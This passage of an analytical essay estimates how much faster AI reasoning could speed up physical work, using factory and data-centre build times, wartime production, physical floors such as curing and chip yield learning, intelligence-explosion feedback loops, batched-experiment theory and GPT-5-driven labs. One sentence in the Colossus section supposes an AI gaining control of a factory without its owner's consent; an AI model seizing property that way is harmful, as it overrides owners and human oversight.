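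Labour was one of the main limits. The plant was nearly an hour's drive from Detroit, housing was scarce, and the first dormitory didn't open until February 1943. In one month Ford hired 2,900 workers and lost 3,100. Its managers had also laid out the plant too much like a car factory, despite warnings from experienced aircraft builders. The first version of the bomber was generally obsolete when it was ready, so most of these aircraft went to training units. Better judgement could have prevented several of these problems, including Henry Ford's initial refusal to hire women, but new workers would still have needed time to learn the job.

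**Tesla in Shanghai.** Tesla already had a finished product and strong government support when it built its Shanghai factory. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* (2019) reports that Tesla went from permits to a power connection in 168 working days. The article calls this about six months, but at five working days a week it is nearly eight. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, puts the time from groundbreaking to trial cars at eight months. Tesla's *Q3 2019 Update* (2019) reports that the plant was ready for production in ten months, with a capacity of 150,000 cars a year. The first 15 buyers, all employees, received their cars 357 days after construction began, according to DW's *Tesla delivers first China-made Model 3* (2019).

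Tesla signed the agreement for its Shanghai plant in July 2018, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *China-made Tesla Model Y Project was officially launched in Shanghai*. The first deliveries came about 17 months later. Faster thinking might have shortened the six months before construction began, although Tesla also had to acquire land and permits in that period. It would have saved much less time afterwards, because the car already existed. Speed doesn't seem to have made the plant more expensive, since Tesla says it cost about 65% less per unit of capacity than its American production line for the same car.

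Tesla later built a battery plant in the same part of Shanghai. It took nine months from groundbreaking to official operation, three fewer than the car plant, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production* (2025). The battery plant required about a thirtieth of the investment, so some steps apparently take about as long at a small plant as at a large one.

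**Colossus.** Elon Musk's AI company xAI set up Colossus, its first large data centre, even faster. NVIDIA, which made the chips, says the whole build took 122 days, including 19 days from the arrival of the first rack of computers to the start of training. Fortune (2024) reported in early September that xAI had chosen the Memphis site only in June, so some of the 122 days probably came before the choice was public.

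xAI avoided much of the usual time spent putting up a building and waiting for chips. It took over a vacant Electrolux factory, as Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* describes, and used chips that Tesla, another of Musk's companies, had already received. It also brought in portable gas generators so it didn't have to wait for the electricity grid. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood notes that the generators were in an area with poor air quality. xAI then doubled the machine to about 200,000 chips in roughly 92 more days.

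Faster thinking would have made little difference once the equipment was on its way. Even if xAI had spent all 19 days between the first rack and training solving problems, and an AI had solved them instantly, the project would have gone only 1.18 times as fast. The large time savings came from knowing which existing resources to use and having the power to take them. A fast AI could find an empty factory in seconds, but it would still need the owner's consent or some other way to gain control of it.

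Larger AI sites take longer. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Epoch AI expected five data centres to reach a gigawatt that year, each using as much electricity as a large nuclear power plant produces. The fastest, xAI's Colossus 2, was projected to take 12 months.

### Whole industries

The growth of an industry's throughput is a different measure from the latency of opening a new factory. Denain and Rivière compared annual growth before and after six sudden rises in demand. Their annual production multiplier is one year's output divided by the previous year's. For American fighter production, the multiplier rose from 1.25 to 2.8. Over three years, the first rate roughly doubles output, and the second multiplies it by 22.

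For a multiplier *m*, the doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln *m*. The last two columns of the table follow from the multipliers.

| Industry | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | After ÷ before | Doubling time after, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighters, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 |
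| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 |
| World FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 |

Denain and Rivière conclude that demand shocks raised the growth multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. This range excludes rubber, which was above it, and drones, which were below it. Because the factor applies to growth, an industry that was already growing quickly ends up growing much faster than one that had been flat.

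The United States built 331 tanks in 1940 and 29,497 in 1943, an 89-fold rise. Output multiplied by an average of 4.47 a year, but growth was uneven. It rose twelvefold in 1941, sixfold in 1942 and only 18% in 1943. The army had cut its orders by then, so nobody knows how long factories could have kept up the earlier pace. Output grew so quickly partly because carmakers could convert their existing buildings, tools and workers, which meant the country gave up new civilian cars.

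American military aircraft production rose from about 6,000 in 1940 to about 96,000 in 1944. Some of these aircraft were not ready for combat when they left the factory. The army ordered 250 B-29 bombers in September 1941, about a year before the prototype first flew, and had to modify the early ones in Kansas before sending them to war. Ordering early meant that production did not have to wait for the prototype's test flights, but the faults those flights would have revealed had to be fixed on finished aircraft.

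American yards built 2,710 Liberty ships, a simple type of cargo ship, between 1941 and 1945. The first took 244 days from keel-laying to delivery, and the average later fell to about 42. One yard launched a ship less than five days after laying its keel, largely for publicity. Yards achieved such times by building large sections elsewhere and joining them on the slipway, so the day counts exclude much of the work. They do show how soon a slipway was free for the next ship.

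The government accepted an old-fashioned steam engine and a top speed of about 11 knots to get so many ships. Some of the welded hulls cracked, and a few broke in two. Faster thinking might have helped a good deal, because much of the gain came from reorganising the work as yards built the same ship again and again. A better planner could have started with some of those methods, but would still have needed cranes, space for the sections and thousands of trained welders.

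**Synthetic rubber.** Japan's conquests in South-East Asia cut the United States off from most of its natural rubber in early 1942. Chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber, but the United States produced only a few thousand tons in 1941. Output passed 700,000 tons in 1944. By Denain and Rivière's count, building the industry from near zero took four years, despite enormous government spending. Part of the delay came from Congress and the administration arguing well into 1942 over whether to make the main ingredient from petroleum or grain alcohol. Faster analysis might have ended that argument sooner, but the programme also had to compete with other war industries for equipment. Meanwhile, tyre rationing made it harder for workers to get to Willow Run.

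Shell production has risen much more slowly since 2022 than wartime tank production did. US output of 155-millimetre artillery shells grew from about 14,000 a month before the war in Ukraine to about 40,000 by 2025, short of the army's target of 100,000. Shells need explosives and propellant as well as metal casings, and the United States had stopped making TNT, a common explosive, in the 1980s. Better planning before the war could have kept that capacity open, but once the war had started, even a very fast planner would have had to wait for new plants.

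FPV drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, needed no such plants at first. Small workshops raised production to more than 2 million a year using motors, cameras and batteries they could buy ready-made. The low multiplier in the table is for world production, so it probably understates how quickly Ukraine's own output grew. Drone makers can also change a design without refitting a large factory, so faster thinking is more useful to them than to shell makers, but they still have to buy the parts for a better design.

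Denain and Rivière estimate that a new factory for complex machines usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, and six to nine at best. In most Western countries it takes two years or more. Refitting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months, and Ford converted a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. A refit can therefore save more than a year in the United States but very little in China.

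The best-case estimate for China assumes huge demand, unlimited money and ordinary people running the project, and it uses Tesla's Shanghai plant as one of the better guides. An industry's output can still double in less time than it takes to build one factory. American fighter production doubled every eight months during the war because manufacturers expanded or converted many plants at once. An AI with no existing factories to convert will have to wait for its first new one before its output can start growing.

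### Selection bias

These projects are famous largely because they worked. Germany also tried to build a nuclear reactor during the war and never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Bloomberg Businessweek described Tesla's Shanghai factory as a rare case of Musk meeting an ambitious deadline. Willow Run would have looked like a failure in 1943, when a congressional committee published a highly critical report on it.

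Epoch AI's records of AI data centres are less affected by this problem, because the institute follows large sites during construction. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over one year to about 3.6 years from construction to operation. Even among rich companies with strong reasons to hurry, the slowest site takes about three times as long as the fastest. Some of these times are forecasts, and Epoch AI dates each milestone to the earliest date it expects the site to have reached it, so the true times may be longer.

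Ordinary projects are slower still. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months to build the shell of a data centre in most American markets, and an average wait of four years for power. Colossus took four months in total, but few developers have an empty factory, can get chips from a sister company and are willing to run on portable generators.

Selection bias matters a great deal for predicting when a particular AI's factory will open, but less for judging what is possible. One plant that opened in eight months proves that people can build such a plant that quickly, and a faster mind might beat the record. But a particular AI's factory may not have the same advantages. Tesla and xAI were assembling things that already worked elsewhere. An AI building a factory for something entirely new would be more like Y-12's engineers, who found many of their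 mistakes only after switching the machines on. Groves protected himself against such failures by building three enrichment plants, and he needed all three. However fast it thought, an AI with enough workers and equipment for only one factory could not do the same.

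## Which construction delays are physical, and which can be removed?

Building a factory involves some steps that people could do much faster if they chose to, such as approving a permit, and others that nobody can speed up much, such as letting concrete harden. Most stages fall somewhere in between, and what speeds up one may not speed up another.

| Stage | What sets its length | What could shorten it |
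|---|---|---|
| Permits | Laws, officials and objectors | A political decision, or a site that already has permission |
| Design | Engineers' time and missing test results | Faster thinking, until the design needs a new measurement |
| Queue time | Other customers' orders and the supplier's capacity | Paying for an earlier place, buying second-hand, designing the part out |
| Fabrication | Machine hours and the order of the steps | Extra shifts and more machines |
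| Transport | Distance and weight | Air freight for light goods, nearer suppliers |
| Assembly | Crew hours, space and the order of the steps | Round-the-clock work, sections built elsewhere |
| Curing and drying | Chemistry, temperature and thickness | Other materials, thinner parts, curing off site |
| Commissioning | Safe rates of heating, and faults that appear only in operation | Better sensors, spare parts, copying a plant that works |
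| Yield learning (raising the share of products that work) | The time a product takes to pass through the plant, and the number of passes | Faster passes, or learning more from each one |

Working around the clock can make assembly much faster. A crew on one eight-hour shift, five days a week, works 40 of the week's 168 hours, so crews or robots working nonstop would put in 4.2 times as many hours. A 26-week build might consist of 20 weeks of crew work and 6 weeks of curing and drying, when no other work can be done. Working around the clock would cut the build to just under 11 weeks, more than half of which would be curing and drying. Projects that already run night shifts would save less time.

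Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimated many of these delays in 2026 for a model of a fully automated economy. He compared today's times with those he would expect if advanced AI ran everything. For the AI-run case, he removed all regulatory and administrative time and set physical work at the fastest pace anyone has demonstrated, assuming extensive prefabrication and robot crews that work day and night.

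| Delay | Today | With advanced AI, on Binder's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Making most factory goods | 1 to 3 weeks | 2 to 7 days |
| Making steel | 3 days | 1 day |
| Making advanced chips | 90 days | 30 days |
| Growing crops | 60 days | About 50 days |
| Curing precast concrete | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Growing cells for biological drugs | 30 to 60 days | 30 to 60 days |
| Transport | Depends on the goods | 1.3 to 3 times shorter |
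| Commissioning heavy industrial plants | Depends on the industry | About 3 times shorter |

The figures for today are partly based on records. For example, Binder based the chip time on chipmakers' figures and used a US freight survey to find how each good usually travels. The cuts rely much more on judgement, and a uniform threefold cut across most of manufacturing can't be right for every product. Binder says he wrote the appendices with heavy help from AI and that they are less polished than his main text.

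His assumptions could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. They allow only for methods that already exist, so an AI that invented better ones might build faster than they imply. But they assume unlimited numbers of capable robots, which the first AI to order a factory may not have.

### Queue time and fabrication time

A large power transformer takes about three months to make, but a buyer may wait years for one. Binder counts only the three months, because the rest of the wait comes from other customers' orders. He treats aircraft and ships the same way, allowing 9 to 12 months to assemble an airframe and 12 months to build a hull.

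The wait for a new order is roughly the number of orders ahead of it divided by the rate at which the supplier fills them. If a supplier has 360 transformers on order and finishes 10 a month, a new customer waits 36 months. Doubling the supplier's output would halve the wait to 18 months, even if each transformer still took three months to make.

A rich buyer could cut the wait from years to weeks by paying someone near the front of the queue for an almost finished transformer, provided it suited the new site. But this only moves the delay to the seller. An AI that wanted one factory could avoid much of the queue this way, but if it wanted thousands, it would run out of places in the queue to buy and have to wait for more transformer factories.

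Adding capacity can also expose another queue further up the supply chain. Transformer makers need a special grade of steel, so a second shift of workers helps little if the steel mill has no more to sell. Planning helps because someone who foresees the shortage can order the steel and expand the transformer factory at the same time.

Binder can reasonably leave out queues because he wants to find how fast an economy could grow once it had the right mix of factories. But his three months is not a good estimate of the delivery time for the first AI-run project, which would have to buy its transformers in today's market.

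### Physical floors

Binder lists five processes that limit how much AI could shorten construction: the hardening of concrete, the curing of furnace linings, the conditioning of catalysts, biological growth and the improvement of yields in chip factories. Each sets a minimum time for a particular material or method. A project can sometimes avoid the wait by using a different material or method, or finish it before it delays other work.

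**Concrete** hardens because cement reacts with water. Engineers commonly specify the strength it must reach after 28 days, though builders can often carry on well before then. Warmth and faster-setting cements speed up the reaction, but too much heat can leave the concrete weaker. Binder's two weeks are for precast parts, which harden at another site. If they harden while a crew digs the foundations, the two weeks don't add to the total construction time. A steel frame replaces much of the concrete, but the building still needs foundations.

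Allied Mineral (2025), which makes heat-resistant furnace linings, advertises that spraying on a lining takes up to 75% less time than laying bricks. This is a seller's best case and covers only installation. Many sprayed linings contain water or another liquid, so they must then dry and sinter, meaning that heat bonds their particles together. Operators raise the temperature slowly because trapped steam can crack or burst the lining.

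Thickness matters a great deal to drying. When moisture has to diffuse through a solid, the drying time is roughly proportional to

*L*<sup>2</sup> / *D*,

where *L* is the thickness and *D* measures how easily moisture moves through the material. A lining half as thick therefore dries in about a quarter of the time. It also lets more heat escape and probably wears out sooner, but a builder in a great hurry might accept that. Choosing a thinner lining, or a material with a higher *D*, is the kind of decision where better thinking can shorten a wait that looks purely physical.

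Catalysts, the materials that speed up reactions in a chemical plant, often arrive in an inactive form. Operators activate them with hot gas and must heat them gradually to avoid damage. Some manufacturers sell pre-activated catalysts, which moves this wait to another site.

The growth of living cells is harder to speed up, but starting with more cells shortens the wait. Going from *N*<sub>0</sub> cells to *N* takes log<sub>2</sub>(*N*/*N*<sub>0</sub>) doublings. Starting with 1,000 times as many cells saves about ten doublings, or roughly ten days for cells that divide once a day, though someone must have grown the larger stock beforehand. Similarly, Binder allows only 90 days for timber because loggers can cut trees that are already standing. Once those ran out, builders would have to wait for new trees to grow.

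Commissioning has no clear minimum time. Part of it is slow heating and filling, and the rest is finding faults. At Y-12, rust in the cooling oil damaged the magnets only after operators had switched them on. An AI with good sensors might find the cause within seconds, but somebody would still have to clean or replace the magnets. Copying a plant that already works avoids many of these faults, which is one reason to expect an AI's second factory to open faster than its first.

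### The chip factory

A fab, or chip factory, combines nearly all of these delays. C.C. Wei, who runs the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, says a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up, or three to five in all, with "no shortcuts" (Nenni 2026, *TSMC to Elon Musk*). Wei was answering a question about Terafab, which Focus Taiwan describes as Elon Musk's plan to make chips for Tesla's cars and robots and for SpaceX's spacecraft. He had a commercial reason to discourage a possible competitor, but he also knows more than almost anyone about building fabs.

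TSMC's schedules allow a partial check. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei gave dates for three new fabs that will use the company's 3-nanometre process, which had been in volume production since late 2022. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on the third-quarter call, adds a fourth fab and updates the date for Arizona.

| 3-nanometre fab | Position in 2026 | Volume production due |
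|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | Announced by April | First half of 2027 |
| Second fab in Arizona | Building finished by April, machines going in by October | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Second fab in Japan | Switched to 3-nanometre by April | 2028 |
| Further fab in Tainan | Announced in October | First half of 2028 |

The Arizona building was finished at least 14 months before its planned volume production, which agrees with Wei's figure of one to two years. The dates also suggest that location matters. TSMC expects the new Tainan fab to reach volume production before the Arizona one, even though the Arizona building was already complete when Wei announced both dates. Tainan has a large cluster of TSMC fabs, and having experienced staff and suppliers nearby probably helps. However, these are announcement and production dates, so they do not show how long construction takes in each country.

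The schedules also give some indication of how much time money can save. In April, TSMC planned to spend close to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and Wei said it was trying hard to bring equipment deliveries forward. By October, the plan had risen to between $60 billion and $64 billion, and the company had nearly 25 projects under way. Over the same six months, the date for the Arizona fab moved from the second half of 2027 to the third quarter of that year. More money may save much more time if a company spends it before ordering the machines.

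TSMC also gets more 3-nanometre chips without waiting for new buildings, by converting machines that now make 5-nanometre chips. This reduces its output of 5-nanometre chips.

Lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns, are especially hard to supply. The most advanced fabs need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. ASML depends on other suppliers for parts such as very precise mirrors. A fab therefore can't benefit from a better machine design until ASML has built the machine and technicians have installed it. Chipmakers may also delay adopting machines that already exist. According to 张, TSMC will not adopt the next generation, called High-NA, until 2030, when Wei expects it to be mature and cheap enough for mass production.

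**Yield learning.** Once the machines are in place, an advanced fab takes about 90 days to process a wafer, the silicon disc on which chips are made. The fab builds up each chip in layers, through hundreds of steps that must be done in order. At first, many chips fail. Engineers trace a fault to a particular step, change it and send through another batch. If the fault shows up only in finished chips, they must wait about 90 days to find out whether the change worked. They can therefore make only about four such attempts in sequence each year, or four to eight during a ramp-up of one to two years.

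Engineers can learn some things faster by inspecting wafers partway through, running only a few of the steps, or sending many variations through together. But if a change to an early layer causes trouble in a late one, they may need a full pass to see it. Better reasoning could reduce the number of passes, *n* in the formula *n* × *t*, because fewer batches would be needed to find the true cause of a fault. The time per pass, *t*, could also be shortened, since wafers spend part of the 90 days waiting for a free machine. If each pass took Binder's 30 days, a fab could make 12 sequential attempts a year.

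A fab that copies a process from another site also needs fewer passes, because most of the learning is already done. TSMC prefers to introduce its newest process in Taiwan, where its researchers can work closely with production staff. Its next major process, A14, should begin trial production in 2027 and volume production in 2028.

djbinder doubts that slow chip production would hold back an entire automated economy, because it needs only a small share of the economy's physical capital, and building more fabs can make up for their longer lead times. This is a good argument about throughput. If each fab takes four years instead of two, an economy can still have as many chips as it wants later on by starting more fabs now. But starting more fabs doesn't bring the first new chips any sooner. Binder also assumes that AI needs about as much computing power as a human brain. He accepts that a cost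 1,000 times higher could be a strong drag on growth, though he expects the drag would not last long. He had not studied chips in detail when he wrote this, and said he might be missing a bottleneck hidden within a larger sector.

### Thinking also depends on hardware

The fast AI itself runs on chips, and if the number of chips is fixed, its owner usually has to choose between running many copies and running fewer copies faster. Running more copies and also running them faster takes better software, better chips, or more chips and electricity. Gwern describes wiring a model into a chip as one way to speed it up, but this would also have to wait for a fab to process the wafers.

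Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, describes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. The table gives the main delay in each loop, the estimated chance that it could keep accelerating by itself, and how far it could raise effective compute (computing power adjusted for software efficiency).

| Feedback loop | Main wait | Chance of acceleration | Possible gain in effective compute |
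|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes better AI software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | 10<sup>12</sup> times |
| AI designs better chips | Many months to adapt fabs and make the chips | About 65% | 10<sup>6</sup> times |
| AI and robots make more chips | Years to build fabs | About 80% | 10<sup>5</sup> times, using energy captured on Earth |

These are rough guesses, and the chances leave out human obstacles such as regulation. The loop with the shortest wait is also thought least likely to sustain itself. Some software improvements take much less than three months, because developers can improve a finished model without training a new one. Hardware waits also vary. A fab can often start making a new chip design immediately, but an improvement to ASML's machines has no effect until ASML builds and installs the new machines.

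Forethought argues that the longer delays will shrink because the fastest feedback loop, software improvement, will produce better AI that finds quicker ways to build fabs. How much this helps depends on how far software can improve without new hardware. In one scenario, software improvements raise effective compute a millionfold or more within months, and the resulting AI shortens the hardware delays before progress slows. In another, software stalls after a gain of about 1,000 times, and further progress starts slowly because it requires new chips and fabs. If software improvements and better chip designs together can't sustain acceleration, the early pace depends on fabs from the start.

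Recent experience gives some support to those who expect large gains from software. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in AI capabilities. Anthropic, where Jared Kaplan is chief science officer, used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Some of the gains come from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Three successive Claude Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

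But the size of the final training run leaves out the experiments that came before it. Kaplan himself calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research compute)<sup>0.45</sup>.

With this formula, 1,000 times as much thinking on the same chips gives about 45 times as much progress. That would still be an enormous acceleration, but the formula may overstate the gain from such a large change. It assumes that extra thinking can make up for missing experiments without limit. If thinking and experiments each limit what the other can achieve, progress will reach a ceiling. Tadepalli also disputes an estimate by METR that AI itself caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research.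 He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will buy more compute for their experiments, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half.

Some algorithms also need large computers to deliver most of their benefit. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient in training runs of 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 28 times as efficient at 10<sup>17</sup>. The extrapolated figure is 91 times at the scale of the runs for which researchers introduced it in 2017. A researcher limited to small machines would have seen a much smaller improvement, so some apparent progress in algorithms depended on progress in hardware.

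Davidson, one of the three who described the feedback loops, thinks this makes only a small difference. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), he guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, which leaves little time for growing compute to inflate the results. He asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the question. Until they do, Kaplan's observation is good evidence that AI can improve quickly without much larger training runs, but weaker evidence that it could do so with no new chips.

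For now, a leading AI company can also get more chips by buying or renting a larger share of existing ones. Epoch AI estimates that the top developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. If they used 40%, taking over all the rest would multiply their supply by only 2.5. After that, their supply could grow only as fast as the world's total, which depends on how quickly chipmakers can build fabs and get them working.

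## Can many experiments at once replace experiments in sequence?

Running experiments side by side can make a research project thousands of times shorter, a few times shorter or no shorter at all, depending on how often researchers need one result before they can choose or start the next experiment. In the formula *n* × *t* + *L*, *n* is the number of rounds, so with enough equipment a round of 1,000 experiments takes no longer than a round of one.

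Suppose a laboratory wants to know which of a million unrelated chemicals kill a certain bacterium, and each test takes a week. The result for one chemical reveals nothing about the others, so the laboratory can test them all at once. With a million test wells it would finish in a week, instead of the roughly 19,000 years it would need with one well. Real tests sometimes give wrong results, so a second round is usually needed. If 1% of useless chemicals appear to work by chance, the laboratory will spend another week retesting about 10,000 false hits. It could avoid that extra week by testing every chemical three times at the start, but this would take three million tests instead of roughly 1,010,000.

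Finding a threshold is different. Suppose an additive works only above a certain dose, and the laboratory can set the dose to any of a million levels. A test in the middle of the remaining range rules out half of it. Since 2<sup>20</sup> is just over a million, a laboratory that runs one test per round needs 20 rounds. With *k* tests per round, it can divide the remaining range into *k* + 1 parts and learn which one contains the threshold. For *N* levels, it needs log *N* / log(*k* + 1) rounds, rounded up.

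| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests | Speed-up over one test per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 9 | 6 | 54 | 3.3 |
| 999 | 2 | 1,998 | 10 |
| 999,999 | 1 | 999,999 | 20 |

Here 999 times as much equipment makes the search only ten times faster. Getting rid of the last extra round takes another thousandfold increase.

Extra equipment doesn't let steps run at the same time when each step needs the physical product of the one before. A plant breeder who needs ten generations has to grow them one after another, because the seeds for the fifth don't exist until the fourth has flowered. A vaccine trial can't give the second dose before the first. With more greenhouses, the breeder could choose from more plants in each generation and might reach the same result in eight generations instead of ten, but each generation would still take just as long to grow.

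### How few rounds are enough?

Most research falls between the chemical screen and the plant breeder. Mathematicians study these cases with the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. A learner has *K* options with unknown average payoffs and can make *T* trials. Regret is the total payoff the learner loses by not choosing the best option every time.

In *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019), Gao, Han and colleagues divided the trials into *M* batches and let the learner see results only at the end of each batch. Their method tests all the remaining options equally, drops those that are clearly worse than the leader, and repeats this until the last batch, which goes entirely to the best survivor. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, its worst-case regret is

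√*K* × *T*<sup>1/(2 − 2<sup>1−*M*</sup>)</sup>.

Fully sequential learning, in which the learner sees each result before running the next trial, gives √*K* × *T*<sup>1/2</sup>. The exponent approaches ½ very quickly as *M* grows. For a million trials, the formula gives these rough comparisons.

| Batches (*M*) | Exponent of *T* | Regret compared with a million sequential trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 times |
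| 2 | 2/3 | 10 times |
| 3 | 4/7 | 2.7 times |
| 4 | 8/15 | 1.6 times |
| 5 | 16/31 | 1.2 times |

Five rounds therefore do almost as well as a million. The number of batches needed grows only as log log *T*, so a much longer series of trials would need just a few more. Gao and colleagues also proved that no other method can do much better with the same number of batches, even if it changes the batch sizes as results come in.

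More rounds help when the best option leads by a clear margin, because a sequential learner can then use its early results to do much better than in the worst case. Matching that learner takes about log *T* batches for *T* trials. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) shows that once the number of batches reaches a constant multiple of log *T*, seeing every result immediately improves the expected regret by no more than a constant factor. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, so a million trials would still need relatively few rounds unless the constant is very large.

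These results assume that the learner has a complete list of options from the start, that the options' average payoffs stay the same, and that there is enough equipment to run enormous batches. They also count every poor trial as a loss, which makes sense in medicine, where a poor trial means a patient received the worse treatment. A laboratory that cares only about the final answer can ignore these losses, and could find the best option in a single round if it tested every option often enough. Neither theorem covers research in which a surprising result suggests an option that nobody had listed.

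Many automated laboratories use a related method called Bayesian optimisation, which assumes that similar recipes give similar results. For this kind of search, Li and Scarlett (2021), in *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Few Batches*, proved that near-optimal regret takes at most

⌈log<sub>2</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *T*⌉ + 1

batches, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a million tests the limit is six. The batches start small and grow, with 1,000 tests in the first, about 32,000 in the second and 178,000 in the third. The result requires a smooth relationship between recipe and outcome, and it treats the number of adjustable ingredients as fixed. With many ingredients the guaranteed regret becomes very large, but sequential methods have the same trouble, so it isn't a reason to prefer them.

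### Searches that parallel tests barely shorten

In other searches, each round reveals only one useful fact, however many tests it contains. Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, studied algorithms that search for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface with sharp creases in *n* dimensions. In each round, an algorithm can measure the surface's height at many points, up to any fixed power of *n*. They proved that, in the worst case, this gives essentially no faster progress over roughly the first *n*<sup>1/3</sup> rounds than measuring one point per round. The error after *r* rounds is still proportional to 1/√*r*, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

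Arkadi Nemirovski proved a similar result in 1994, using a different measure of distance. Balkanski and Singer did not know of it when they wrote their paper, and they describe their contribution as limited because of his result.

Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization*, explain why parallel search helps so little on Nemirovski's surface. The surface's shape depends on a series of hidden directions, and each one masks those that come after it. The algorithm could skip ahead only by guessing a later direction, but in a space with very many dimensions almost every guess is nearly perpendicular to the right direction. Similarly, in a treasure hunt where each clue gives the location of the next, a thousand people can't finish much sooner than one if there are too many places to search at random.

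Bubeck and colleagues raised the limit from *n*<sup>1/3</sup> rounds to about √*n*. For a surface with a million dimensions, this raises it from 100 rounds to 1,000, ignoring logarithmic factors. Parallel queries do help beyond this point.

The proofs apply only if the surface has creases and many dimensions, and the algorithm has no way to learn about it except by measuring points. If there are only a few dimensions, a laboratory can cover the whole space with a grid and finish in one round. The proofs also concern the worst possible surface, which mathematicians built to make its lowest point hard to find, and a real chemical reaction is unlikely to be so difficult. They show that more equipment cannot always replace experiments in sequence, but they do not show how often real research faces this limit.

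Parallel work helps far more in some other searches. Balkanski and Singer contrast their result with problems of diminishing returns, such as choosing where to put a limited number of sensors when each extra sensor adds less than the one before. With *n* possible sites, older methods needed a number of rounds proportional to *n* to find a good approximate answer, while newer ones need about log *n*.

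### Automated laboratories

In 2025, OpenAI tried to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper by connecting its language model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. This technique makes proteins without growing living cells, by mixing DNA with an extract of cell machinery and many other ingredients. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of work in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 designed each batch of mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and the results went back to GPT-5. A typical plate held 78 different mixtures, with four copies of each.

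| Round | Plates | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 had no experimental data |
| 2 | 32 | Results from the first round |
| 3 | 64 | Some extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | Better DNA and cell extract, internet access, data tools and a paper on the previous record |
| 5 | 62 | Results from the fourth round |
| 6 | 128 | A new way of scoring GPT-5's designs |

The best mixture made a standard test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. The six rounds covered 29,527 mixtures, and the whole project covered more than 36,000 in six months.

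The reactions usually ran for 20 hours, so six rounds account for about five days, or 3% of the six months. The rest of the time included preparing and running the plates, correcting faulty ingredients, buying new ones and making better cell extract. Even the last three rounds took two months in total, or about 20 days each. More robots and quicker support from staff could therefore have saved much more time than removing a round. If every round had taken two days, the experiments would have finished in under two weeks.

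It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from learning between rounds. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) stresses that GPT-5 set the record within three rounds of getting tools and relevant papers. But Ginkgo's staff had improved the DNA and the extract just before that jump in performance, and nobody ran all the mixtures in a single batch for comparison. The record also applies to only one protein. When the team tried one of the new mixtures on twelve others, only six reached levels visible in a standard test.

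**A materials laboratory in Berkeley** had a much more rigid limit. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes using robots and GPT-5 to search for lithium compounds that could serve as solid battery electrolytes. The laboratory made 352 samples in 53 days. People designed the first 77 samples and 12 later ones, and AI agents designed the other 263. People also did part of the testing by hand.

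Preparing a sample took just over an hour of machine time, but heating it took 21 hours on average. The laboratory had two furnaces that held six samples each, so 352 samples needed at least 30 heating cycles, or 26 days. With 59 furnaces it could have heated every sample in a day, but then it could not have used the results from some samples to choose others.

One compound conducted poorly when the laboratory heated it to 450°C, because its ingredients had not fully reacted. An AI agent noticed this and raised the temperature in later attempts to 500°C and then 550°C. A closely related recipe then reached about three times the original conductivity. A laboratory with many more furnaces could have tried every recipe at all three temperatures from the start. This would have tripled the number of samples, but fixing this particular fault would not have required learning between rounds.

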